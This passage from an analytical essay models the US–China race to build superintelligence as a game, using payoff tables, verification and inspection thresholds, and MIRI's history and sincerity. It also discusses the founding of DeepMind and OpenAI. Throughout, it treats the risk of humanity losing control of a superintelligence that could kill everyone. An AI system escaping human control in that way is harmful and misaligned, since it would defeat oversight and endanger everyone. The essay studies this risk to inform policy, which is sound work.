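| Chance that the rival builds (q) | Building pays if the chance of control (p) exceeds | Largest risk of losing control worth taking |
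|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 43% | 57% |
| 90% | 13% | 87% |
| 99% | 1.5% | 98.5% |

On the table's payoffs, fear alone may not stop a race. A government that is 90% sure its rival is building should build too, even if it thinks it has an 80% chance of losing control of the machine. Its estimate of whether the rival is building matters at least as much as its estimate of that danger.

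The table also shows which warnings support racing to build. The median expert in the late 2023 survey put the chance of extinction at 5%. Someone who accepts that figure, and ignores other ways of losing control, sets p at 95% and should build whether or not the rival does. At a p of 1%, which is closer to the book's "everyone dies", building is the better choice only if the chance that the rival builds is above 99.3%. Even against a rival who is sure to build, building too raises our average only from 0.2 to 0.6, on a scale where nobody building is worth 60.

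The race inference is therefore much stronger against a moderate warning like Dario Amodei's than against Yudkowsky's. Amodei has put the risk at 10% or more, and he is also one of the company leaders who want democracies to develop AGI before authoritarian states do.

A credible agreement weakens the inference by lowering q, the chance that the rival builds. Suppose a government puts p at 30%. If it thinks its rival is 90% likely to build, building is worth about 19 and holding back about 11. If inspections bring q down to 20%, building is worth about 28 and holding back about 49. The government fears the machine as much as before, but it now has good reason not to build it.

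A government with p at 80% would build even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, so lowering q alone would not change its decision. To do that, an agreement must also lower the value of building by more than 20 points, for example through sanctions or the threat of sabotage.

The formula treats q as a fact about the rival that our choice doesn't affect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is the racers' main mistake. They take no stand on what to do against an opponent certain to race whatever we do, because they doubt such an opponent exists. A country that races gives its opponent a reason to race, and may persuade it that mutual restraint was never possible.

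Suppose the rival will certainly build if we do, and p is 5%. Building then gets us an average of 3 points, and holding back is better if it has even a 4% chance of leading the rival to hold back too. If p is 50%, that chance has to exceed 40%. So the more someone believes the warning, the less likely the rival's restraint has to be for them to prefer holding back.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

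The 60% threshold depends on the payoffs, and other people would choose different ones. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, sets the value of nobody building at zero and compares how bad doom is with how good winning is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, which the essayist finds plausible, the threshold is 1%.

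By that measure, the payoffs of 100, 60 and 0 favor racing. Winning gains 40 points over the present and losing control loses 60, so the disaster is only one and a half times as bad as the victory is good. With a ratio of 99, even the median expert's 5% produces an assurance game. One reader of the essay objected that winning might be worth far more than this, and that a leader hoping to escape death from old age might take large risks to get superintelligence soon. That seems right about some individuals, though the essayist doubts that many government leaders think this way.

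How bad it would be to lose to a rival doesn't affect which game the two sides are in, because the 20 points for a rival's victory don't enter the comparison between 100p and 60. They matter only when we fear that the rival will build, and even then less than one might expect. If we regard a rival's victory as no better than extinction and change the 20 to 0, the threshold at q = 50% falls from 43% to 40%.

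The value we assign to a world without superintelligence matters more when the rival seems likely to hold back. If we raise it from 60 to 90, we should race a rival who is holding back only if p is above 90%. But at q = 90%, the threshold for racing rises only from 13% to 20%. So people who highly value the world as it is still have reason to race if they are nearly sure that someone else is about to build superintelligence.

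Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reach a similar division with a different model. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that somebody will certainly develop AGI, and let two countries choose only between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects risk. If either country hurries, both bear a shared cost c. If one hurries and the other does not, the careful one has a chance x of arriving first, below one half. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

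(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

where A is the benefit of arriving first and B the benefit of arriving second. The left side is what a country gains by hurrying while the other is careful. If the shared cost is greater, both can be careful without either wishing it had hurried. So despite their title, Abraham and colleagues do not find that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. Their model applies better to proposals for slowing down than to a ban, since nobody in it can prevent AGI altogether.

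In a second version, the countries choose a pace in each round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI along the way. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the careful pace brings better returns in the meantime. A country can also threaten to hurry in every later round if the other cheats. That works only if each can see what the other is doing, and a country that expects AGI next year has little reason to care about the threat. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND analysis, likewise suggests that adding existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

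Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had been making the case less formally for years. In TIME in 2023, she argued that one side can in theory win a classic arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move. She compared this race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, so it would be better to sprint first and more carefully than Bob.

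Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, also questioned the idea that restraint would be a heroic act against everybody's interests. People everywhere avoid eating sand without needing a treaty, because hardly anyone benefits from eating it. If superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it, and people knew this, then not building it would be more like not eating sand than like a prisoner's dilemma. She added that societies have slowed even valuable technologies, including human cloning and nuclear energy, because of worries about safety or ethics.

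Companies and countries are visibly racing, but Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people can race even when it isn't in their interest. She imagines cities competing to drag the largest wooden horse through their gates. Each fears that its enemies will get the treasure inside, but nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Other cities' haste is a poor reason to bring one in. Arbel and Tokson (2026) similarly argue, in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, that the supposed race with China is neither a race nor worth running.

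Grace's distinction defeats the common argument that racing must be rational because everyone is doing it. But q measures what the rival will do, wise or not. If a rival is determined to build an AI that would destroy us as well as them, their foolishness does not protect us. We might still have reason to join the race if there were some chance that the AI would turn out to be very beneficial instead.

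### When racing makes the machine harder to control

The argument so far has assumed that p stays the same however many sides build, but it probably wouldn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute a decade before the pause letter, models why.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, from none to complete. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended and causes no disaster. Every team would like to be safe, but each can improve its chance of winning by being slightly less safe than the others.

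Suppose that teams can differ in capability by no more than they can in safety, that no team knows how capable anyone is, and that every team thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams thought a competitor's success was only half as bad as a disaster, they would have no reason to take any risk.

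Advocates of building first stress how terrible it would be for the rival to win, but on this model, the more strongly both sides believe that, the more safety they will sacrifice. The premise that we would use superintelligence much better than our rival therefore undermines the premise that whoever builds it will control it. For example, a speech about the horrors of a Chinese victory is slightly bad for American safety if Chinese officials feel the same way about an American victory.

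Lower safety makes an agreement not to build more valuable, but it doesn't remove the temptation to break it. Suppose that p is 70% for a side that builds alone and can take its time, and 40% if both build in a hurry. If the rival holds back, we get 70 by building and 60 by not building. If the rival builds, we get 24 by building too and 14 by holding back. Both sides therefore still build, and they lose more by it than before.

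However, the advice changes if hurrying lowers the chance of control enough. Suppose p falls to 20% when both race. Then joining the race gets us 12, and leaving the rival to work slowly gets us 14. On these payoffs, it is better to stay out whenever a race would cut the chance of control to less than a third of what a lone builder would have. "They will build it anyway" is then no reason for us to build, because our entry would make control much less likely.

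Aschenbrenner would instead conclude that America should lengthen its lead, because if care depends on having time, a country with a long lead has a higher p than one with a close rival. That follows as long as the lead is real. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone could keep a lead, since competitors can copy a leader's advances, steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Aschenbrenner shares the worry about theft and wants far tighter security, so they disagree mainly about whether it would come in time.

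### When the two sides disagree about the danger

In the model, both sides also believed the same p. Suppose instead that we think the builder has a 30% chance of keeping control, and the rival thinks it is 80%. The rival will build regardless of what we do. Knowing this, we compare 18 points for building with 6 for holding back, and build too, even though we would get 60 if nobody built. One optimist is enough to start a race, and pessimists may join it without changing their minds about the danger.

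A campaign that convinces only one of two rivals may leave the race going, with one participant more frightened than before. This seems a better objection to warning than the claim that warnings mean "build it first", and it is an argument for warning both rivals. Campaigners who hope to convince Washington first and Beijing later should take it seriously, particularly if they expect Washington's fear alone to keep it out of the race.

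Two sides that agree about the danger may still choose differently if one is ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, model a leader and a laggard who each choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing for safety. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition, but not all of the paper's results support one.

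For evenly matched rivals with winner-takes-all stakes and little technological uncertainty, their formulas make a race the only stable outcome if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is between about 1.6 and nine times as bad, the two sides face an assurance game. Above about nine times, each side would rather pause even if the other raced.

Now suppose the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. If catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". The leader can be cautious because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard's best hope of winning is to skimp on safety. A leading country in this position can't expect the laggard to follow its example and pause.

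They also find that doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence favours restraint. If they double their measure of uncertainty, a race between evenly matched rivals stops being inevitable when catastrophe is only about 0.8 times as bad as victory is good, instead of 1.6 times. A convincing warning may remove that doubt. It encourages racing by persuading leaders that superintelligence is feasible, but discourages it by persuading them that the result would be disastrous. A leader who believes only that it is feasible has been pushed towards a race, and this is perhaps the closest the models come to supporting the critics.

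### Secret building and weak verification

People who favour racing have a good reply to proposals for agreements not to build. Hunter Ash, whom the 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and so can retaliate if another country fires first. Ash argues that building superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that keeps its promise not to build has no way to respond to one that builds in secret and succeeds. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

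Aschenbrenner compares a treaty restricting superintelligence to a ban on all nuclear weapons. Under such a ban, a small secret arsenal would be decisive, and a country that broke a superintelligence treaty and got a few months ahead might also gain an overwhelming advantage. He thinks both agreements would be far less stable than the arms cuts of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a cheater who secretly built a few more would have gained very little.

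Both are right that a victim of cheating could not retaliate. But a side that could cheat also has to want the machine. In the model, a side that builds alone and undetected gets 100p. If p is below 60%, that is less than the 60 it would have got by keeping its word. Building in secret tempts only a side that thinks it will probably keep control, or that fears the other side is already cheating. Ash's figure of 50% likewise depends on treating doom as exactly as bad as victory is good.

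The objection about secrecy is therefore largely the same as the objection about disagreement. If leaders on both sides were convinced that the machine would escape, neither side would have much reason to build one secretly. But if some of them privately thought otherwise, their government's promise would mean little without inspection, and a treaty signed by frightened leaders might not last if a bolder leader came to power.

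Inspection need not be perfect to make restraint the better choice. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma by giving each state 10 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it builds alone and 0 if it holds back alone. With those numbers, a state does better by holding back if there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will keep its word. They think outsiders could spot the huge data centres that a project would need, and that whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into chips could help. They admit that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

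Inspectors may also learn too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that arms control often fails because monitoring close enough to catch cheating also exposes military secrets. Katzke and Futerman, who discuss this finding, expect the problem to be smaller for superintelligence than for AI in general, since a state could keep its largest training centres away from the computers its army uses. In the two-team case in *Racing to the Precipice* with a 50% chance of disaster, letting the teams see each other's capabilities raises that chance to 67%, because a leader who sees a competitor close behind takes less care over safety. Inspectors should therefore report whether anyone is building, but would do well not to reveal who could build fastest.

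The more frightened the parties are, the less reliable inspection needs to be. With the payoffs of 100, 60, 20 and 0, a government that puts p at 30% should keep to an agreement unless it thinks the other side is more than 71% likely to be cheating. That threshold falls to 33% at a p of 50%, and to about 19% at 55%. Weak verification could sustain a treaty between governments that believed Yudkowsky and Soares, but it would probably fail between governments that thought the danger was serious and the odds were slightly in their favour.

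Such governments might turn to threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine a proposal for states to deter one another by sabotaging any project that gets too close to superintelligence. They think this could delay such projects, since even an optimistic government would hesitate to spend a fortune on a data centre that its rival would wreck. But if projects became too secure for hackers and saboteurs, states could stop them only with missiles, and a government might fire at a data centre after misjudging what was inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that deterrence could last indefinitely, because better algorithms would gradually make huge data centres unnecessary.

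The best argument for racing rests on present conditions. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described two barely controlled races, one among companies and one between superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the United States and China. A leader who puts p at 50% and believes that description has a reason to keep building this year. The same leader has a stronger reason to seek an agreement, because a race is worth 30 points to each side and mutual restraint 60.

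## Do those who call for a halt want it built later?

Most of the agreements that campaigners propose would end once somebody knew how to build superintelligence safely, so critics suspect that "stop" really means "stop until we, or people we trust, can build it". This version of the claim about motive deserves the most attention because it doesn't assume a hidden monopoly and rests largely on what the campaigners have published. MIRI is the natural group to test the claim on because it began by trying to build superintelligence.

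### MIRI's change of aims

Yudkowsky founded the organisation with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute. Its aim, according to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into what would make such a machine friendly to people, and decided he had been completely wrong about morality. Around 2003 the institute turned to the problem now called alignment.

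He did not call for a halt then. He later wrote that in 2001 he had noticed the problem but had not said "Stop", because he hadn't grasped on a gut level that nature was allowed to kill him. The institute still meant to build the machine, but safely. *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres's article in Truthdig, includes his forecast from the early 2000s that the institute's team would build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010".

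Wei Dai (2025) revisits this plan in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, having opposed it at the time. Dai cites an old remark that Yudkowsky "usually talks about MIRI in particular", or some equivalent group, creating a friendly AI. Dai adds that everyone on the forum LessWrong knew this twelve years earlier, but that evidence for it is now hard to find. One participant in the discussion recalled that MIRI had kept its research closed, trusted nobody else to build superintelligence, and expected to use it in a way that would probably have disempowered some governments. Another defended the plan by saying that "if you don't solve it you don't build it".

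So the suspicious reading is roughly right for those years, when MIRI did hope to build advanced AI itself. Whether its present call for a halt serves the same hope is a separate question.

MIRI's alignment work began with building a community of researchers, moved to mathematical theory, and then turned in 2017 to a more engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this last push had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI spent two years looking for other plans. In 2023 it put policy and public communication first, partly because the public and officials had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) describes its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research to make advanced AI possible "without catastrophic outcomes". This description omits the early years when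 the aim was speed, which MIRI's 2024 history included.

The order of events suggests that the call for a halt is not a pretext. MIRI gave up its main research programme more than two years before it made a halt its priority, whereas a group that wanted its rivals to wait while it finished its own machine would have kept working on it. A critic could answer that a competitor who has lost would also want the race called off. That is possible, but such a competitor would presumably hope to re-enter later, and Yudkowsky and Soares now propose to leave the work to others.

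### Goertzel's charge

Goertzel gives a less flattering account in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He has known Yudkowsky since the late 1990s, was for a while the Singularity Institute's head of research, and now leads a project to build an AGI system called Hyperon. He recalls that in 2000 Yudkowsky visited his New York company, Webmind, which was openly trying to build AGI, to persuade the staff to stop or at least think very hard about safety. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to create AGI.

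Goertzel thinks the contradiction has lasted for decades. He writes that Yudkowsky has "oscillated" between "only I can build safe AGI" and "anyone who builds AGI will kill everyone". Both phrases are Goertzel's summaries, and he gives no source for either.

The visit to Webmind is the most awkward part of this for Yudkowsky, because asking others to stop while preparing to continue suggests a wish to go first. But Goertzel is recalling a conversation from about 25 years earlier, and his memory fits poorly with MIRI's statement that in 2000 it wanted to speed everything up. Yudkowsky may have been changing his mind that year and held some of both views.

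"Oscillated" is harder to defend. Goertzel says in the same essay that the 2025 book tells "basically the same story" Yudkowsky has told for 15 or 20 years, which would be surprising if Yudkowsky kept changing his position. MIRI seems instead to have changed its position twice, from speed to safety around 2003 and from building safely to calling for a halt after 2020. The two slogans are compatible once their conditions are stated, since one can believe that anybody using today's methods would kill everyone and that somebody with much better methods would not. A reader also noted in the comments that the book's warning covers only machines built with anything like current techniques.

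Goertzel says he has no doubt that Yudkowsky believes the message. He objects to inconsistency and bad reasoning, so his complaint gives little support to critics who want to prove a secret plan.

### When would the halt end?

MIRI has said openly, though not prominently, that it hopes somebody will build superintelligence one day. Its *Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024) gives its objective as a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development. A footnote adds that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic", and that MIRI wants humanity to build them, "but only once we know how to do so safely". In May 2026 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, talked on the podcast Clearer Thinking about the abundance that a superintelligence could bring if people could steer it.

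Other proposals would end the halt differently. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, a declaration against superintelligence, had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. That month Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Torres wants the halt to be permanent and cites the protest group Stop AI as an ally.

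| Proposal | Words that set the end of the halt | Would anybody build it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | "until such a time as it can be developed safely" | Allowed, perhaps after decades |
| Statement by the Future of Life Institute | "not lifted before there is" scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" | Left open |
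| Plan by the AI Futures Project | "delay the creation of superintelligence to 2040" | Yes, under a deal between the United States and China |
| Torres in Truthdig | "a permanent ban of all efforts to build ASI" | No |

The Statement leaves the matter open because "not lifted before" sets a minimum. Its conditions must be met before the prohibition can end, but meeting them doesn't require anyone to end it or to build superintelligence. People who never want superintelligence and people who look forward to it could therefore both sign, and did. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), collects some of their reasons. Yoshua Bengio talked about what the world must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while the historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary". Stuart Russell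 said that the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The signatories disagree about building superintelligence, so a claim about what they secretly want can be true of only some of them.

The 2040 plan is the clearest case of campaigners who want superintelligence built. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, America and China track down an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They set a ceiling on what AI systems may do, and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and set those AIs, under guard, to work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040, though Alexander says people should wait until 2100 if the AIs are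 advising that by 2040.

He also explains why the planners would not wait longer at the start. Treaties lapse, as New START, the last limit on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, did in 2026. A cheater could train a decisive AI on the hidden 1.5% of chips in a little over a decade. If computing keeps getting cheaper, inspectors will eventually have too many small sites to watch. So the two countries "go as fast as possible without compromising on safety". Critics could fairly quote that phrase, but each government would have agreed to give up its chance of being first.

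Axios reports that the planners don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, and many who favour racing agree. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, has divided people who worry about AI safety into those who would "race to superintelligence safely", usually because they think it inevitable, and those who say "don't race". The essay *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls this division counterproductive, and *AI 2040* gives that view some support because it fits neither description well.

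### Leaving it to cleverer people

Yudkowsky and Soares would leave building and aligning advanced AI to people with enhanced minds. MIRI's 2024 update reports that both think humanity should not even attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first improve human minds, for instance by copying them into computers. MIRI also favours this route because regulators may find it hard to tell when AI has become safe to develop, whereas the risks of enhancing people are far lower and success is easier to recognise.

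"Until people we trust can build it" describes this plan better than "until we can build it", unless "we" means humanity, though those trusted people do not exist yet.

Kokotajlo has doubts about relying on enhanced children. He asked, in the discussion of his plan under the AI Futures Project's announcement, what would happen if they "just race as fast as possible" to superintelligence and got there sooner because they were cleverer. He also thought that greatly raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least forty years, even if everything went extremely quickly. His correspondent replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop those who raced, and might find ways to delay superintelligence for longer. Neither can know who is right, but Kokotajlo's worry that the proposal might fail to prevent a race among people not yet born would be a strange objection from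 someone who wanted to win a race now.

Some of his colleagues are sympathetic to a longer wait. The plan includes an alternative called Plan S, which in one reader's version is a halt of more than 25 years. One of the planners wrote in the same discussion that it "might even be better than Plan A".

### Dean Ball's objection to "until"

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the Statement's conditions would put superintelligence in the wrong hands. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, Ball argued that nobody can find out by speculation whether a superintelligence is safe. Researchers have to build it, or at least large parts of it, and test it in confinement. Under a prohibition, he said, only a "specially sanctioned group" could do that legally, giving it a monopoly, perhaps as a worldwide cartel of governments. Marketing AI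 Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his earlier verdict that this would be "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", since governments already control armies and police.

Dean Ball, who saw the Statement's conditions as a route to a government monopoly, wrote that he "would have remained silent" if it had merely said "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the drafters added the conditions to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the exchange, doubts that Ball would have kept quiet. A reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that the Statement would stamp on AI "more or less forever", because no technology from fire to the mobile phone had ever met such conditions.

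Tegmark replied that the law needn't create a sanctioned builder, or even define superintelligence. Governments already make drug companies show independent experts that a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms. A firm that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. AI companies could likewise compete to meet a safety standard, and they would bear the burden of proof. Dean Ball answered that aviation regulators approve aircraft by checking engines and other parts against detailed standards, and that AI is too general for this. He feared that a regulator with powers broad enough to cover everything AI does would end up protecting established industries from useful competition.

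Tegmark deals with the problem of monopoly better than with the problem of testing. A drug company runs its trials on a drug that exists, and a reactor's designers can calculate its risks because they understand the physics. Evidence that a superintelligence is safe would have to come from theory and weaker systems, or somebody would have to build something close to one under guard. Anyone who wants the halt to end one day should be able to say who would build it. Tegmark might answer that if no company can supply the evidence, the prohibition stays.

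Scott Alexander defended the Statement on different grounds, arguing that people can usefully establish that they don't want something before they agree on how to prevent it. He also asked why even Dean Ball's version of the policy would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark added that campaigners had called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". These replies justify signing a short statement but leave the design of the halt for later.

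Dean Ball is predicting what a prohibition would produce. He does not claim that the signatories want a cartel, and his argument would be just as good if they were all sincere.

### One vision of the future

In Truthdig, Torres writes that the campaigners Yudkowsky and Soares "want to build ASI [artificial superintelligence] as quickly as possible" and merely think that people aren't ready yet. On this view, they and the companies they attack share a vision of digital minds spreading through space and eventually replacing our species. Torres argues that they would not count this as human extinction, because they count such descendants as human.

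Torres quotes Yudkowsky telling Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist, in late 2024 that he had no objection to "a better organism" taking his place, but worried that it wouldn't be better. Yudkowsky also said that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, though he insisted that nobody faces such a choice.

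Some of what supporters of the 2040 plan have said strengthens this critique. Alexander promises accelerationists more than they ask for, with triple-digit economic growth where the economist Tyler Cowen wants double-digit, and a cure for cancer by 2035 where the investor Marc Andreessen might want one by 2050. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". Only 8% of Americans still do paid work by the mid-2030s in the scenario, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Alexander also reports that the team left the fate of the galaxies, including what sort of auction should divide them, out of the main text for fear of putting off officials in Washington. They published that material in an epilogue and a supplement, so they did not conceal their larger vision, but they expected it to be unpopular.

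Torres's complaint about candour is partly fair. The book tells readers that humanity "could still decide not to build it", and many will take this to mean never. Careful readers will find the qualification about current techniques, but MIRI's wish to see superintelligence built appears more plainly in a footnote elsewhere. People who support a ban because they never want superintelligence have good reason to care about this, since their allies may stop supporting the ban once they think the conditions for building it have been met.

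Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and that companies such as OpenAI should stop now. But Torres wants a permanent ban, partly because of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that no safeguard could hold forever over a machine that keeps rewriting itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment can be solved in principle. This disagreement matters a great deal for the next century, though it doesn't change what they want companies to do this year.

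The weak part of the charge is the phrase "as quickly as possible." It fits Alexander's description of the 2040 plan fairly well. It is true of Yudkowsky and Soares only in the sense that they want advanced AI built once it can be done safely, which they expect to take decades.

### Does wanting it later mean racing now?

Someone who hopes to have superintelligence someday has more to lose from a failed attempt today. In the earlier model, a controlled superintelligence was worth 100 to its owner and a world without one was worth 60, so a country whose rival held back would gain by building only if its chance of control was above 60%. Suppose a government thinks twenty years of research would raise that chance from 30% to 90%, and that both countries would then share the superintelligence and each get the full 100. Holding back is now worth 90 instead of 60, because it preserves the later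 opportunity, so building alone today would have to offer better than a 90% chance of control.

The calculation changes if there is an even chance that the agreement to wait collapses into a race at today's odds. If the chance of control today is 30%, holding back is worth 54 and building alone is worth 30, so the government still waits. If the chance is 70%, holding back is worth 66 and building alone is worth 70, so it builds. Wanting superintelligence eventually can therefore support a race, but only for someone who is also confident about control now and doubts that the agreement will hold. Campaigners like Yudkowsky have no such confidence about control.

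In the discussion of Dai's essay, at least one signatory of the Statement argued that people must race to build a friendly AI before somebody builds an unfriendly one, while also trying to ban the unfriendly kind. The signatory meant working with others to solve alignment as fast as possible: "My race is cooperative, their race is adversarial." Another participant replied that OpenAI had made the same mistake when it drifted from wanting AGI to benefit everyone to wanting to be the one that built it. That warning is sensible, because people who sincerely intend to build carefully can come to think that nobody else will be careful enough.

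Campaigners' conduct would show whether a condition was only a pretext. The plainest sign would be preparations to build, such as buying chips, hiring engineers to make models more capable or taking money from investors who expected a product, while asking everyone else to stop. Musk's new company in March 2023 is evidence of this, and so is Flare if Goertzel remembers correctly. It would also be suspicious if campaigners reserved for themselves the right to decide when the condition had been met, or declared it met when their own project was ready and nothing else had changed. Another test is whether they would accept a safe machine built by a rival, or a permanent ban if safety proved impossible.

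By these tests MIRI looks sincere. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, far too little to train a leading model, and its projected 2026 budget goes mostly to outreach, governance research and running costs. It still does a small amount of alignment research. The book has cost it far more to produce and promote than it has earned. But years ago MIRI made its research secret by default, for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such secrecy protects the public or an advantage. When a reader of the appeal asked for a list of past projects and their costs, an employee replied that people exaggerate how much MIRI withheld for fear of speeding up progress, but did not supply the list.

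The Statement gives the decision to scientists and the public, whom the campaigners do not control, so it would serve them poorly if they wanted advanced AI for themselves. The 2040 plan is easier to abuse, because existing companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would keep training and selling models below the ceiling. If one of them endorsed the plan and then lobbied each year to raise the ceiling before the safety work was done, critics would have good evidence that its support for a slowdown was a pretext.

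## Did the warnings help to found the companies now racing?

People who sincerely want a halt today may still have helped to start the race. On 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the post, which Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces, Altman said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind to raise money when hardly any respectable investor would discuss the subject, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

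Altman had a motive to suggest that Yudkowsky shared the blame, since Yudkowsky was publicly accusing companies like OpenAI of endangering everyone. Torres, who cites the remark in Salon as support for the same charge, accepts that Altman was partly trolling. Yudkowsky had also written two months earlier that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met. Still, Altman is a good witness to what led him to start OpenAI, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't dismiss his remark. They repeat it in their book, among effects of MIRI's work that they "now regard with ambivalence or regret". In a footnote they add that if the remark is true, it is true despite Yudkowsky's objection that OpenAI was "a terrible, terrible idea".

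### An introduction at the Singularity Summit

Yudkowsky and Soares are more definite about DeepMind. They write that MIRI introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to their first major funder at a conference it organised.

Legg already belonged to Yudkowsky's circle. Torres traces him to SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky set up in 2001, and later to LessWrong. There, in 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century". Hassabis came to AI by another route. He was a chess prodigy who wrote a best-selling computer game as a teenager and wanted to build AI long before it worked. *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, quotes Mallaby as saying Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd".

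But the Singularity crowd included an investor, the billionaire Peter Thiel, who had started the Singularity Summit with Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2006. According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the 2010 meeting, and his lecture there was "an alibi" for a minute with Thiel. Mallaby said at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that Hassabis didn't mention his company at first. He talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight, because Thiel was a strong chess player, and Thiel invited him to his house the next day to hear the pitch. Mallaby says Thiel invested $2 million for half the company, but Torres gives the sum as $1.85 million.

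Another *Book Review*, on the blog Millicosm, relays a version in which Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who then introduced both founders to Thiel. This agrees with what Yudkowsky and Soares say. It need not conflict with the chess story, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction without taking part in the conversation that followed.

None of these accounts suggests that fear of AI persuaded Thiel. According to McDowell (2026), Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that his business plan in 2010 was "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else". Thiel had said at the previous year's summit that a robot uprising was not his biggest fear, and he seems to have liked DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else believed in it. Jaan Tallinn, who invested in 2011, is a better example of a warning that led to an investment. Torres reports that Yudkowsky's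 essays had convinced Tallinn that AGI might end humanity.

Mallaby thinks DeepMind had nowhere else to go. Its first product was more than a decade away, and "there was no plan B". If he is right, a conference run by people who feared superintelligence made possible the first of the companies now trying to build it.

### Musk, Altman and the fear of Google

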